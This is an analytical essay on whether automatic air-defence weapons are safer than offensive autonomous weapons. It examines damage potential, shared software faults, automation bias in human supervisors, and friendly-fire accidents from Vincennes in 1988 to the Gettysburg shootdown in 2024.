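Suppose a base's interceptor drone mistakes light aircraft for enemy drones as often as an army's hunting drone does. People who trust the defensive weapon more can still argue that its mistakes do less harm, because they happen close to the base and somebody there can prevent the next one. This argument is about the harm that follows an error, so it could hold even for a weapon that errs often.

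### What a failing weapon can do before it stops

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) separates the probability of a failure from its consequences. In his account, people lose control of a weapon when it stops behaving as they intend, even if every part of it is working. The weapon's damage potential is the harm it can do from then until somebody corrects it or it stops by itself. That harm depends on how destructive each shot is, what is nearby, how long people take to react, how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can reach.

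A rough estimate of the number of false engagements is:

time until somebody stops the weapon ÷ time between shots

The number also cannot exceed the shots in the magazine or the objects within reach. The following cases are hypothetical and assume that every shot is a mistake and that there is always something to shoot at.

| Weapon | What stops it | False engagements |
|---|---|---|
| One battery that fires every 10 seconds | Its crew, after 30 seconds | about 3 |
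| The same battery, with 16 missiles | An empty magazine, because nobody notices for five minutes | 16 |
| 20 such batteries that share one error | Their crews, after 30 seconds | about 60 |
| 100 single-use attack drones without a radio link | Each drone's own explosion | up to 100 |
| One such drone | Its own explosion | 1 |

The usual argument for defence compares a battery that has an alert crew with a hundred attack drones. The battery does better because its crew reacts quickly and the drones are so numerous, but neither fact follows from whether a weapon is defensive or offensive. An army that launched its attack drones ten at a time, and checked the results before launching more, would risk at most ten false engagements before each check.

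Weapons with a high damage potential can still do less damage on average if they fail rarely enough. If the battery goes wrong on one day in 100 and the drones on one day in 10,000, the battery makes an average of 0.03 false engagements a day and the drones make 0.01. An army might still prefer a few small accidents to one day on which its drones destroy a hundred of its own vehicles. Scharre is mainly concerned with such days, which could be catastrophic even if autonomous weapons failed less often than weapons under human control.

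Scharre illustrates the point with four radar-hunting weapons that might all have the same seeker and the same fault. The HARM missile can hit a wrong target only if one is in view during its short flight. The Harpy has hours to find one, but it destroys itself in the attack, so each Harpy can hit only one wrong target. The third weapon, a reusable drone that sends a picture to a distant operator and waits for approval, would be limited in much the same way as the HARM. The fourth, a similar drone that needs no approval, could keep firing at wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, perhaps over 8 to 24 hours and thousands of miles.

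All four weapons are offensive, but they differ greatly in how much damage they can do. An air defence battery has many missiles and can reload, so the number of mistakes it can make is closer to the reusable drone's than to the Harpy's. Its main advantage over the drone is that it has a crew beside it.

### The claimed limits on harm

The restraints that Scharre and Horowitz described, such as firing only at objects and keeping operators nearby, should limit the harm from a mistake. A battery also stays in one place and eventually runs out of ammunition. Each of these limits has exceptions, some of them serious.

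When a weapon fires only at objects, most of its mistakes do little harm. If a gun shoots at a false echo, a bird or a friendly drone, no one at the target is killed. But some objects carry people, and Patriot missiles killed three airmen by mistake in 2003. An airliner can carry several hundred people, far more than most vehicles an attack drone might hit. So a typical defensive mistake may do less harm than a typical offensive one, but the worst defensive mistake does much more.

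Keeping a weapon in a fixed location confines the harm to the area within its range. The people in that area are often those the weapon is meant to protect, such as aircrews returning to the base or residents of the surrounding town. Even when the weapon works perfectly, they are at some risk from falling wreckage. If a missile flying level at 300 metres a second breaks up 500 metres above the ground, the pieces take about ten seconds to fall and, without air resistance, would land three kilometres further on. Air resistance shortens that distance, though much less for an engine or an unexploded warhead than for thin sheet metal. Interceptors that miss can also fall on people unless they destroy themselves in flight.

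Debris from an interception poses little danger at sea. Over a city, it can kill people, though usually fewer than the attack would have killed. If the target was never a threat, the interception puts people below at risk without protecting anyone.

Phalanx can fire for only about 21 seconds before its magazine is empty, which limits the damage a runaway gun could do. But even a false engagement that hurts nobody uses up ammunition, and a ship that has fired all its shells at a flock of birds can't defend itself until the crew reloads. An enemy can try to cause this with cheap decoys. Commanders who respond by buying larger magazines also increase the damage a runaway gun could do.

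Having an operator nearby is probably the most valuable of these limits. Scharre writes that nearby crews communicate with the weapon by cable, whereas an operator in another town has only a data link. The same attack that makes the weapon fire could also lock out the distant operator. Hall adds that machines lack the common sense and general frame of reference that help people recognise false data.

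Distance also raises the question of what a weapon should do when it loses contact. Scharre describes three designs for uncrewed vehicles:

- A fail-safe vehicle attacks only targets that people have already approved, and can defend itself only by jamming or other non-lethal means.
- A fail-dangerous vehicle is under the same restriction when it attacks, but may use limited lethal force in self-defence.
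- A fail-deadly vehicle may also attack new targets that nobody has approved.

Scharre thinks limited self-defence by a fail-dangerous vehicle might be justified, and he doubts that armies need fully autonomous offensive weapons. This somewhat favours defence, but a fail-dangerous vehicle has no operator beside it who could pull out a cable. Having such an operator did most to make ship guns acceptable, and an army gives up that limit when it puts automatic defences on uncrewed vehicles.

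### Batteries that share one error

A software fault in one autonomous weapon is likely to be in every weapon of that type. Scharre contrasts this with human error, which varies from person to person. One soldier may make a terrible mistake, but thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once.

The worry that one error could set off many weapons at once applies to air defence as well as to swarms of attack drones, though writers raise it more often about swarms. A country may run the same software in all its batteries and connect them so that they share one picture of the sky, assembled from several radars. If the network labels a returning friendly squadron as hostile, every battery receives the same label. Even if each crew stopped its own battery within 30 seconds, the batteries might already have fired dozens of missiles between them.

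A network can also prevent mistakes, since a radar that views the same patch of sky from another angle may reveal that a track is false. Whether connecting batteries makes them safer depends on whether each one checks the information it receives before acting on it. A cautious design might let batteries share tracks but require each to confirm a target with its own radar before firing. This would delay firing and rule out shots at missiles that only a distant radar can see.

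### What it costs to hold fire

The comparison so far has covered only the harm from firing, but a fair one must also include the harm from not firing. A ship may sink if its defences ignore a real missile, while the owner of an attack drone that finds no suitable target usually loses a drone and an opportunity. Defenders therefore have a good reason to fire on weaker evidence than an attacker would need.

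Let *p* be the chance that an approaching object is hostile. Let *C* be the number of people who would die if it is harmless and the crew shoots it down, *H* the number who would die if it is hostile and gets through, and *s* the chance that an interception succeeds. Firing saves *p* × *s* × *H* lives on average and costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. It therefore saves more lives than it costs if:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *s* × *H*)

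Suppose a missile would kill 40 sailors on average and interceptions succeed 80% of the time. If the object might instead be an airliner with 150 people aboard, the crew should fire only if it is more than 82% sure that the object is hostile. If the alternative is a light aircraft with two people aboard, the threshold falls to about 6%. If the alternative is an empty drone, a mistaken shot would kill no one.

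The same alarm can therefore justify a shot in one place and not in another. A system whose alarms are right half the time would be adequate where light aircraft are the only harmless traffic, but far from adequate under an airline route. The calculation leaves out a great deal, including the law, the loss of the ship and the political consequences of destroying an airliner. It also treats firing and doing nothing as the only choices. A crew that can jam the missile's seeker, launch decoys or call the aircraft by radio risks less by waiting.

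If holding fire is very dangerous, a sensible navy will set its defensive guns to accept more false engagements than it would accept from an attacking weapon. The danger of failing to intercept can justify those mistakes, but it gives people who call defence safer no reason to expect fewer of them.

### How much time there is

Supporters of automatic defence argue that there is often no alternative, because nobody could approve each shot in time. The argument is easy to check for a ship, because the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is quite close. A standard approximation for the distance at which radar can first see it is:

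distance in kilometres = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

The heights are in metres, and the figure 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere. For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about 92 seconds, and a supersonic missile flying at 850 metres a second covers it in about 32 seconds.

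The crew does not get all of this time. The radar must follow the missile for long enough to establish a track, and an interceptor must then fly out to meet it before it comes too close. The time that remains for a decision is:

(horizon distance − intercept distance) ÷ missile speed − intercept distance ÷ interceptor speed − time to track and launch

Suppose that tracking and launching take 15 seconds, and that the interceptor averages 900 metres a second.

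| Missile speed | Time to decide if the crew wants to hit it 10 km away | If it accepts 3 km |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | about 33 seconds | about 64 seconds |
| 850 m/s | none | about 11 seconds |

A crew has enough time to consider one missile in thirty-three seconds, but if four arrive together, it has about eight seconds for each. The crew can think for longer if it accepts a closer interception, but it probably won't have time for another shot if the interceptor misses. Against a supersonic missile, a captain who wants a distant interception must let the system fire by itself.

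The shortage of time is partly a result of what equipment the navy has bought. Raising the ship's radar from 20 to 40 metres would add only about 26 seconds of warning against the slower missile. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the missile from about 235 kilometres, if it could distinguish the missile from the waves. This would give about 13 minutes of warning against the slower missile and more than four and a half minutes against the faster one. Keeping an aircraft up constantly is expensive, and a small ship on its own can't do it, but a fleet that could afford the aircraft has a weaker case for leaving every decision to a machine.

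Lack of time also fails to justify automatic weapons that guard against people on foot, such as a border gun that fires by itself. Scharre calls the military value of automatic anti-personnel weapons questionable at best, because an attacker cannot run far in the time an operator needs to approve a shot.

### What a supervisor can do in that time

A supervisor who can't approve each shot may still be able to stop the weapon after a mistake. But armies have the strongest case for automatic fire when engagements are too fast for a person to approve each shot, and that speed also makes it harder to intervene. Scharre compares the problem to a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic, where a steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger only the illusion of control. According to the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, one reason for militaries to keep people in the chain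 of decisions is the risk that weapons will kill their own side faster than people can intervene.

A few seconds can be enough to decide whether to fire if the decision is simple and the operator has prepared for it. American bases have used a system called C-RAM to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds, which are usually in the air for well under a minute. The software tracks friendly aircraft and marks off sectors of sky where the gun must not fire. An operator checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no aircraft is in the way, then presses a button to approve the shot. Scharre admires this arrangement because the pause between engagements gives people a chance to stop one error from leading to several.

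A person can react quickly in the right circumstances, as in an American air attack over Serbia in April 1999 that Scharre also describes. The crew of an F-15E was steering a guided weapon towards a suspected radar, using a camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the officer at the controls steered the weapon into an empty field.

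That was an offensive weapon with a person in control almost to the end, so offensive attacks can also be corrected late. But the officer was in a far better position than most supervisors of automatic defences. He was already steering the weapon, had a picture of the target, and could miss on purpose without endangering his own aircraft. A ship's operator sees a radar track that may look exactly like a missile's, and wrongly stopping the gun could kill the crew.

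Even with plenty of time, people may fail to work out what has gone wrong. When the Three Mile Island nuclear plant began to overheat in 1979, its operators knew almost at once that something was wrong. But in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, they took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another was stuck open. A gun crew's task is easier in one respect, because the crew can switch the weapon off without understanding the fault. During an attack, though, the crew must first decide whether the weapon is failing or has detected something they missed.

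Scharre writes in a note that adding a person to a chess computer brings no benefit when players have only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, and may introduce mistakes. He compares this to a saturation attack. The comparison is imperfect because a chess computer knows where every piece is and can't misidentify one. But it suggests that a hurried veto can itself be an error, such as stopping the gun as it is about to hit a real missile.

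Human supervision is most useful before and between engagements. A crew can decide when automatic mode is necessary, set the speed limits and forbidden sectors, and stop firing after a mistake. This may limit the number of false engagements to three rather than sixteen, but stopping after a mistake does not protect the people in the first aircraft.

### Hours of boredom

The 30-second estimate depends on somebody paying attention. In 2004, after the Patriot shootdowns, the general who ran the US Army's air defence school asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question eventually reached Hawley, who had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper.

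Hawley argues that automation changes the operators' job into one that people do badly. They watch for the rare occasion when the machine makes a mistake, instead of carrying out the engagement themselves. Sustaining attention is hard mental work, and long periods without a mistake encourage operators to skip checks. When something unusual happens, they are slower to notice it, and they need time to work out what is happening in the sky before they can intervene sensibly. They also lose the skills they would need to take over, because they rarely use them.

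If Hawley is right, a good record can make the crew a weaker safeguard. A crew would stay suspicious of a gun that made an error about an aircraft every week. A gun that goes ten years without an error is much better, but when it does fail, its crew may never have seen it fail before.

Poor training made matters worse in Patriot's case. Hawley reports that after the 1991 Gulf War the army used less experienced crews and trained them less. Training focused on rote drills to get crews certified for duty, so operators became "brittle" like the software, competent in familiar situations and lost in others. The army had also encouraged them to trust the system without question. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

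This also weakens Scharre's point that human errors vary. Crews who have learnt the same drills and see the same symbols on their displays are quite likely to make the same mistake. Officers who want their crews to act as independent checks would have to let them practise disagreeing with the computer.

After 2003 the army began teaching operators how to question the system's identifications. By Hawley's account in 2017, it had not made the training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, similar incidents still occurred when events departed from the script. Hawley relies on his long experience as a specialist and his reading of the research, not on a measured rate of missed errors, and because he gave an early warning, he has some interest in having been right. But he accepts that defending against a saturation attack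 requires automation, and he warns that operators who trust the machine too little could be overwhelmed.

### Experiments on automation bias

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. They argue that this bias erodes people's ability to control the system. The opposite tendency, rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust, is called algorithm aversion.

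*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting. It surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They first practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learnt after each one whether they were right. They then had ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

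After most answers, participants received advice that was presented as coming from either a human analyst or an algorithm. The adviser was described as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so in 23% of cases.

When the advice came from an algorithm, how often participants changed their answer depended on their knowledge of AI and experience using it. Those with the least background changed their answer an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a modest background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence among people who know a little. This suggests that giving military operators a short introduction to AI might make them more trusting of it than teaching them nothing.

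Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so it was reasonable for them to follow a well-tested adviser. The study is good evidence that background affects how readily people defer to an algorithm, but its main results do not measure how often an operator would approve a false engagement.

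A later study comes closer to that. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covers the easier rounds, where participants could check the algorithm's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

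The cadets also took account of how well tested their adviser was, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when the survey described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still undergoing testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The study suggests that military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, but notes that it cannot prove this. The cadets were better at the task, identifying 77% of the practice aircraft against 52% for the civilians, and a score out of five allows only a rough adjustment for that difference. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar.

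The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and treats this as algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it counts everyone who received correct advice and did not change their answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and an algorithm as the adviser in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials. The study counts 516, so it almost certainly included the cadets whose first answer was already right and so had nothing to change.

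Neither experiment tested vigilance. Participants knew that an aircraft was coming every few seconds, and they formed their own opinion before they received advice. The supervisor of an automatic weapon may wait for days, and then sees the computer's classification before forming any opinion. The supervisor's likely mistake is an error of omission, letting the gun fire because nothing on the screen looked wrong, whereas participants who followed bad advice made an error of commission. Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge that their design could not detect errors of omission.

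Experience does not reliably prevent these errors either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. This agrees with Hawley's account of complacency, though flying an aircraft differs from watching a radar screen. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that research on the problem in modern workplaces with AI remains limited. A realistic experiment would be slow and expensive, but much more informative than another survey. It would put trained crews in front of a simulator for many shifts, with perhaps one false target, and measure how many stopped the weapon.

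### Better crews, better equipment and fewer permissions

Militaries can respond by training their crews better, but *Machine Failing* (2024) warns against treating such accidents purely as the fault of operators. When the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the US Navy initially blamed the crew. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software, and the navy's review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on users. A weapon's operators can't correct a mistake if the display doesn't clearly show which mode the weapon is in or why it has selected a target.

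Some organisations do run dangerous machinery with very few accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. In the next 40 years it lost one submarine, which the programme had not certified. Hawley lists nuclear submarines among the places where people stay wary for years, but thinks Patriot units fall short of that standard.

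Scharre thinks it would be effectively impossible to hold every autonomous weapon in every country to the standard of SUBSAFE. The submarine fleet is a small community within one navy, whereas dozens of countries operate automatic defences.

Commanders can also take away a weapon's permission to fire. After Patriot's second mistake in 2003, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This greatly reduced the danger to friendly aircraft. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles arrived before the campaign ended, which Hawley attributes to luck.

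## What accidents with defensive systems show

The order that kept Patriot from firing in 2003 came after two false engagements killed three airmen in under two weeks. Critics of autonomous weapons often list these engagements alongside other cases in which a defensive system destroyed the wrong aircraft, but the causes differ. In some cases the program misjudged an aircraft, while in others it had the right data and the crew misread it or didn't look. Only the program's misjudgements are direct evidence against rules fixed in advance, though a crew's mistake can kill just as many people.

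### A climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an aircraft that its crew took for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and all of the about 290 people aboard died. The ship used Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers and missiles. Rear Admiral Fogarty compared the system's tapes with what the crew remembered in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

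| Minutes after detection | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away, answering with a code that civil aircraft use | An operator labelled it unknown and assumed hostile |
| 3 | The same code, at about 6,000 feet and climbing | An operator reported a code that Iranian F-14s had used |
| 4 | About 7,000 feet and climbing | The ship announced that it would fire at 20 nautical miles; somebody suggested an airliner |
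| 5 | About 10,000 feet and climbing, 20 nautical miles away | The captain held fire |
| 6 to 7 | 11,000 to nearly 13,000 feet and climbing | An operator reported a descent; the captain turned the firing key |

The F-14 code probably came from another aircraft, and Aegis itself never attached it to the airliner. The operator was using a separate unit that picked up replies from one distance at a time and had to be adjusted by hand. It stayed set to the distance of Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civil airfield, for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried it to the ship.

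The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Fogarty thought the operator might have confused altitude with range, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. Two navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people already convinced of an attack unconsciously make the evidence fit. The captain's air warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown a climb. The large screens could not display altitude. The captain was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and he had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

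The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was tracking the same aircraft. The frigate's captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, and people in the ship's control room were shouting that it was a commercial flight.

Fogarty concluded that the captain of the Vincennes might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude reports had determined the captain's decision, since the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield and not answering warnings. General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal to that decision.

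Aegis might still have shot down the airliner in automatic mode. As Crowe pointed out, the system could not identify types of aircraft. Under a rule to fire at anything that approached on a steady course and ignored warnings, it would also have destroyed Flight 655. The computers held data that pointed to an airliner, but somebody would have had to write a rule that used that data.

Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the main screens and making the query unit follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted crews to practise against a mix of drones, some flying like airliners and others like attackers. Such practice mattered because more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week. The airliner's pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency, and the ship's warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous.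 Less than a month earlier, another American warship had told a British Airways flight to turn, and the turn brought it close to a second airliner.

Early official statements about the shootdown were badly wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor, when it was climbing at a lower speed inside the corridor. One Vincennes crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the aircraft was at that altitude 33 seconds after a missile had hit it. The American military's own inquiry held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle, and Crowe did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters.

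### Two missiles that were aircraft

Patriot's mistakes in Iraq were different because its software did misjudge the targets. It classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and noted that crews had learnt to trust the software. Automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so friendly flights outnumbered hostile missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

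Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. They had no orders to shoot down enemy aircraft. The Tornado was returning to an airfield in northern Kuwait when a battery fired in what its crew believed was self-defence, killing both men in the aircraft. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the battery crew had 60 seconds to decide.

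According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, American investigators blamed the Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder and said that the Patriot crew had followed its rules. Britain's inquiry, published in 2004, accepted that the transponder had probably failed but also blamed Patriot's pre-programmed criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. These criteria covered many kinds of missile and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The inquiry added that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

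The Defense Science Board found that the friend-or-foe system performed very poorly throughout the campaign. The problem had already shown up in exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Batteries were also poorly connected to other radars, which could leave a crew "very much alone". With better connections, the crew might have seen that a friendly aircraft was returning home.

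Accounts differ over how the missile that killed the F/A-18's pilot on 2 April came to be fired. According to the AI Incident Database, which reposts The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), somebody approved the shot. Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a headquarters, intending only to prepare for a possible engagement, told the battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. If Scharre is right, this is the clearest case, among the well-known accidents, of an automatic engagement that nobody had decided on.

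Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriot was shooting at aircraft when the coalition controlled the sky. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, he argued that a system that cannot tell an aircraft from a missile needs much more restrictive rules. A rule against firing at anti-radiation missiles would probably have saved the Tornado, which the crew mistook for one. Stricter rules would have done less for the F/A-18, which the software classified as the kind of missile Patriot was there to stop.

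The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the friend-or-foe system and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors would have helped without software changes if crews knew where the corridors were and pilots could stay inside them.

### Bad data in the Red Sea

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew of one jet ejected before a missile hit it. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

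The Gettysburg used a later version of Aegis, but its crew, unlike the crew in the earlier accident, did not have accurate data. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several faults in the equipment meant to identify the jets. The ship's friend-or-foe system was not working, and the sailors on duty did not know. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been failing for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

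The crew also thought that every friendly aircraft had landed. The Truman's jets had attacked the Houthis, a Yemeni movement, that day, and the Houthis had struck back with drones and missiles sooner than expected. Commanders had then sent some of the jets to intercept the drones and missiles. Two Super Hornets, one of which had recently refuelled the other, were still returning to the carrier. The ship's system showed them as "unknown", and the crew took them for Houthi anti-ship missiles. The published accounts agree that the captain decided to fire, but they do not make clear how much the software contributed to the identification.

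Someone in the air radioed "Stop shooting at us," but the officer on watch for the strike group did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. That is nearly ten times the 30 seconds assumed in the earlier example of a single battery, though the cruiser fired no more missiles at the jets in that time.

The navy's investigators found that the captain's decision was wrong in light of all the information available to him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's published summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and does not mention the faulty equipment. Breaking Defense's headline, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), reflects that emphasis.

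The criticism of the crew was fair but incomplete. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning the day's attack. But a navy officer told reporters that the friend-or-foe problem affected Aegis ships "across the board", and the navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting the software. Scharre's warning about faults that many weapons share therefore applied to the navy's main air defence system during a war. Other ships may have avoided the same mistake only because they had better luck or better crews.

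The easiest safeguard would have been to tell the sailors on duty that their friend-or-foe system was broken. They could then have taken "unknown" to mean that they lacked information, rather than as evidence about the aircraft. Air Force Times quotes the admiral commanding US naval forces in Europe and Africa, who accepted that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

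### Two guns and a misaligned launcher

In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was practising with its Phalanx gun about 1,600 miles west of Hawaii. An American A-6E Intruder was towing a target past the ship, and the gun hit the aircraft instead of the target. Both airmen ejected, and the destroyer rescued them. The next day, The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that a Japanese official suspected a mechanical problem. The newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) later reported that the Japanese investigation blamed the gunnery officer, who gave the order to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position. The investigation also faulted the captain for not noticing.

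Public accounts do not make clear which mode the gun was in. It may well have tracked and fired at the Intruder automatically once the officer had released it, since Phalanx does not read friend-or-foe replies and an aircraft arrives ahead of anything it tows. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* cites two officials who gave conflicting distances. One put the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet, and the other said the cable was 100 metres long. At an assumed speed of 130 metres a second, the crew would have had about 31 seconds between the aircraft and the target at the longer distance, but less than a second at the shorter one. A gap that short would have made the exercise reckless however careful the officer was.

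In October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers. The South African military's inquiry blamed the mechanical failure of a small pin, which had sheared. If that finding is right, no program had classified the soldiers as a target and no operator had approved an attack on them. Some early reports suggested a software fault because the gun could aim under computer control, and the case still appears in arguments about killer robots. A physical stop that kept the barrels from turning towards the other crews would probably have saved the soldiers, whatever the fault.

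The downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 resembled the Vincennes case more closely. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit using a Tor-M1 missile system shot down the Boeing 737 shortly after it left Tehran. All 176 people aboard died.

Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it, so the bearings it gave were off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching the city. The operator tried to report the target, got no reply and fired without the approval the rules required. A Canadian government team found no evidence that anyone had planned to destroy an airliner, but it blamed Iran for leaving its airspace open while expecting an American attack.

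The radar measured correctly but from a false starting point, because people had misaligned it. It produced a convincing but false track, and a person acted on it, so human and machine error are hard to separate in this case. An automatic mode based on direction of approach would have had the same false information. Closing the airspace would have protected the airliner from all of these mistakes.

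### Shootdowns in the war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026 has added at least four American fighters to the list. Three F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by the American command for the region, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. If they are right, a pilot shot down the jets, and the case should be classed with human errors rather than with Patriot's errors.

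The fourth aircraft was an F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports CENTCOM's preliminary finding that another American aircraft had targeted it. The pilot survived, and the full investigation is still under way. It is too early to say what any computer contributed to either incident.

An explosion involving a Patriot missile injured 32 people in Bahrain on 9 March, according to Dawn's *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026). CENTCOM said that day that an Iranian drone had hit a residential area. Twelve days later, Bahrain's government acknowledged that a Patriot was involved but said it had intercepted a drone (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026). Academic researchers traced the missile, with "moderate-to-high confidence", to an American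 battery about seven kilometres away (analysis reproduced in Airwars, 2026).

The public evidence concerns where the missile came from and doesn't settle what it was fired at. If there was a drone, the battery may have engaged the right target and still hurt people in the houses below. A count of false engagements would leave out the incident despite that harm. If there was no drone, the incident would be much closer to the mistakes of 2003.

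### Where the mistakes arose

The 2026 cases are too unsettled to classify. The older ones fall roughly into the groups below, listed with safeguards that the inquiries recommended or that follow from their findings.

| Accident | What the system indicated | How the weapon came to fire | What might have prevented it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civil code | The captain decided, on false reports from the crew | Altitude on the main screens | About 290 |
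| Yugiri, 1996 | Unclear | An officer gave the order too early | Waiting for the pilot to confirm the aircraft's position | 0 |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | The crew accepted the classification | Narrower criteria; a working transponder | 2 |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | Disputed: by approval or automatically | Confirmation from another radar | 1 |
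| South African gun, 2007 | No target | Mechanical failure | A physical stop | 9 |
| Flight 752, 2020 | An aircraft on a false course | The operator decided, without approval | Closed airspace; an aligned launcher | 176 |
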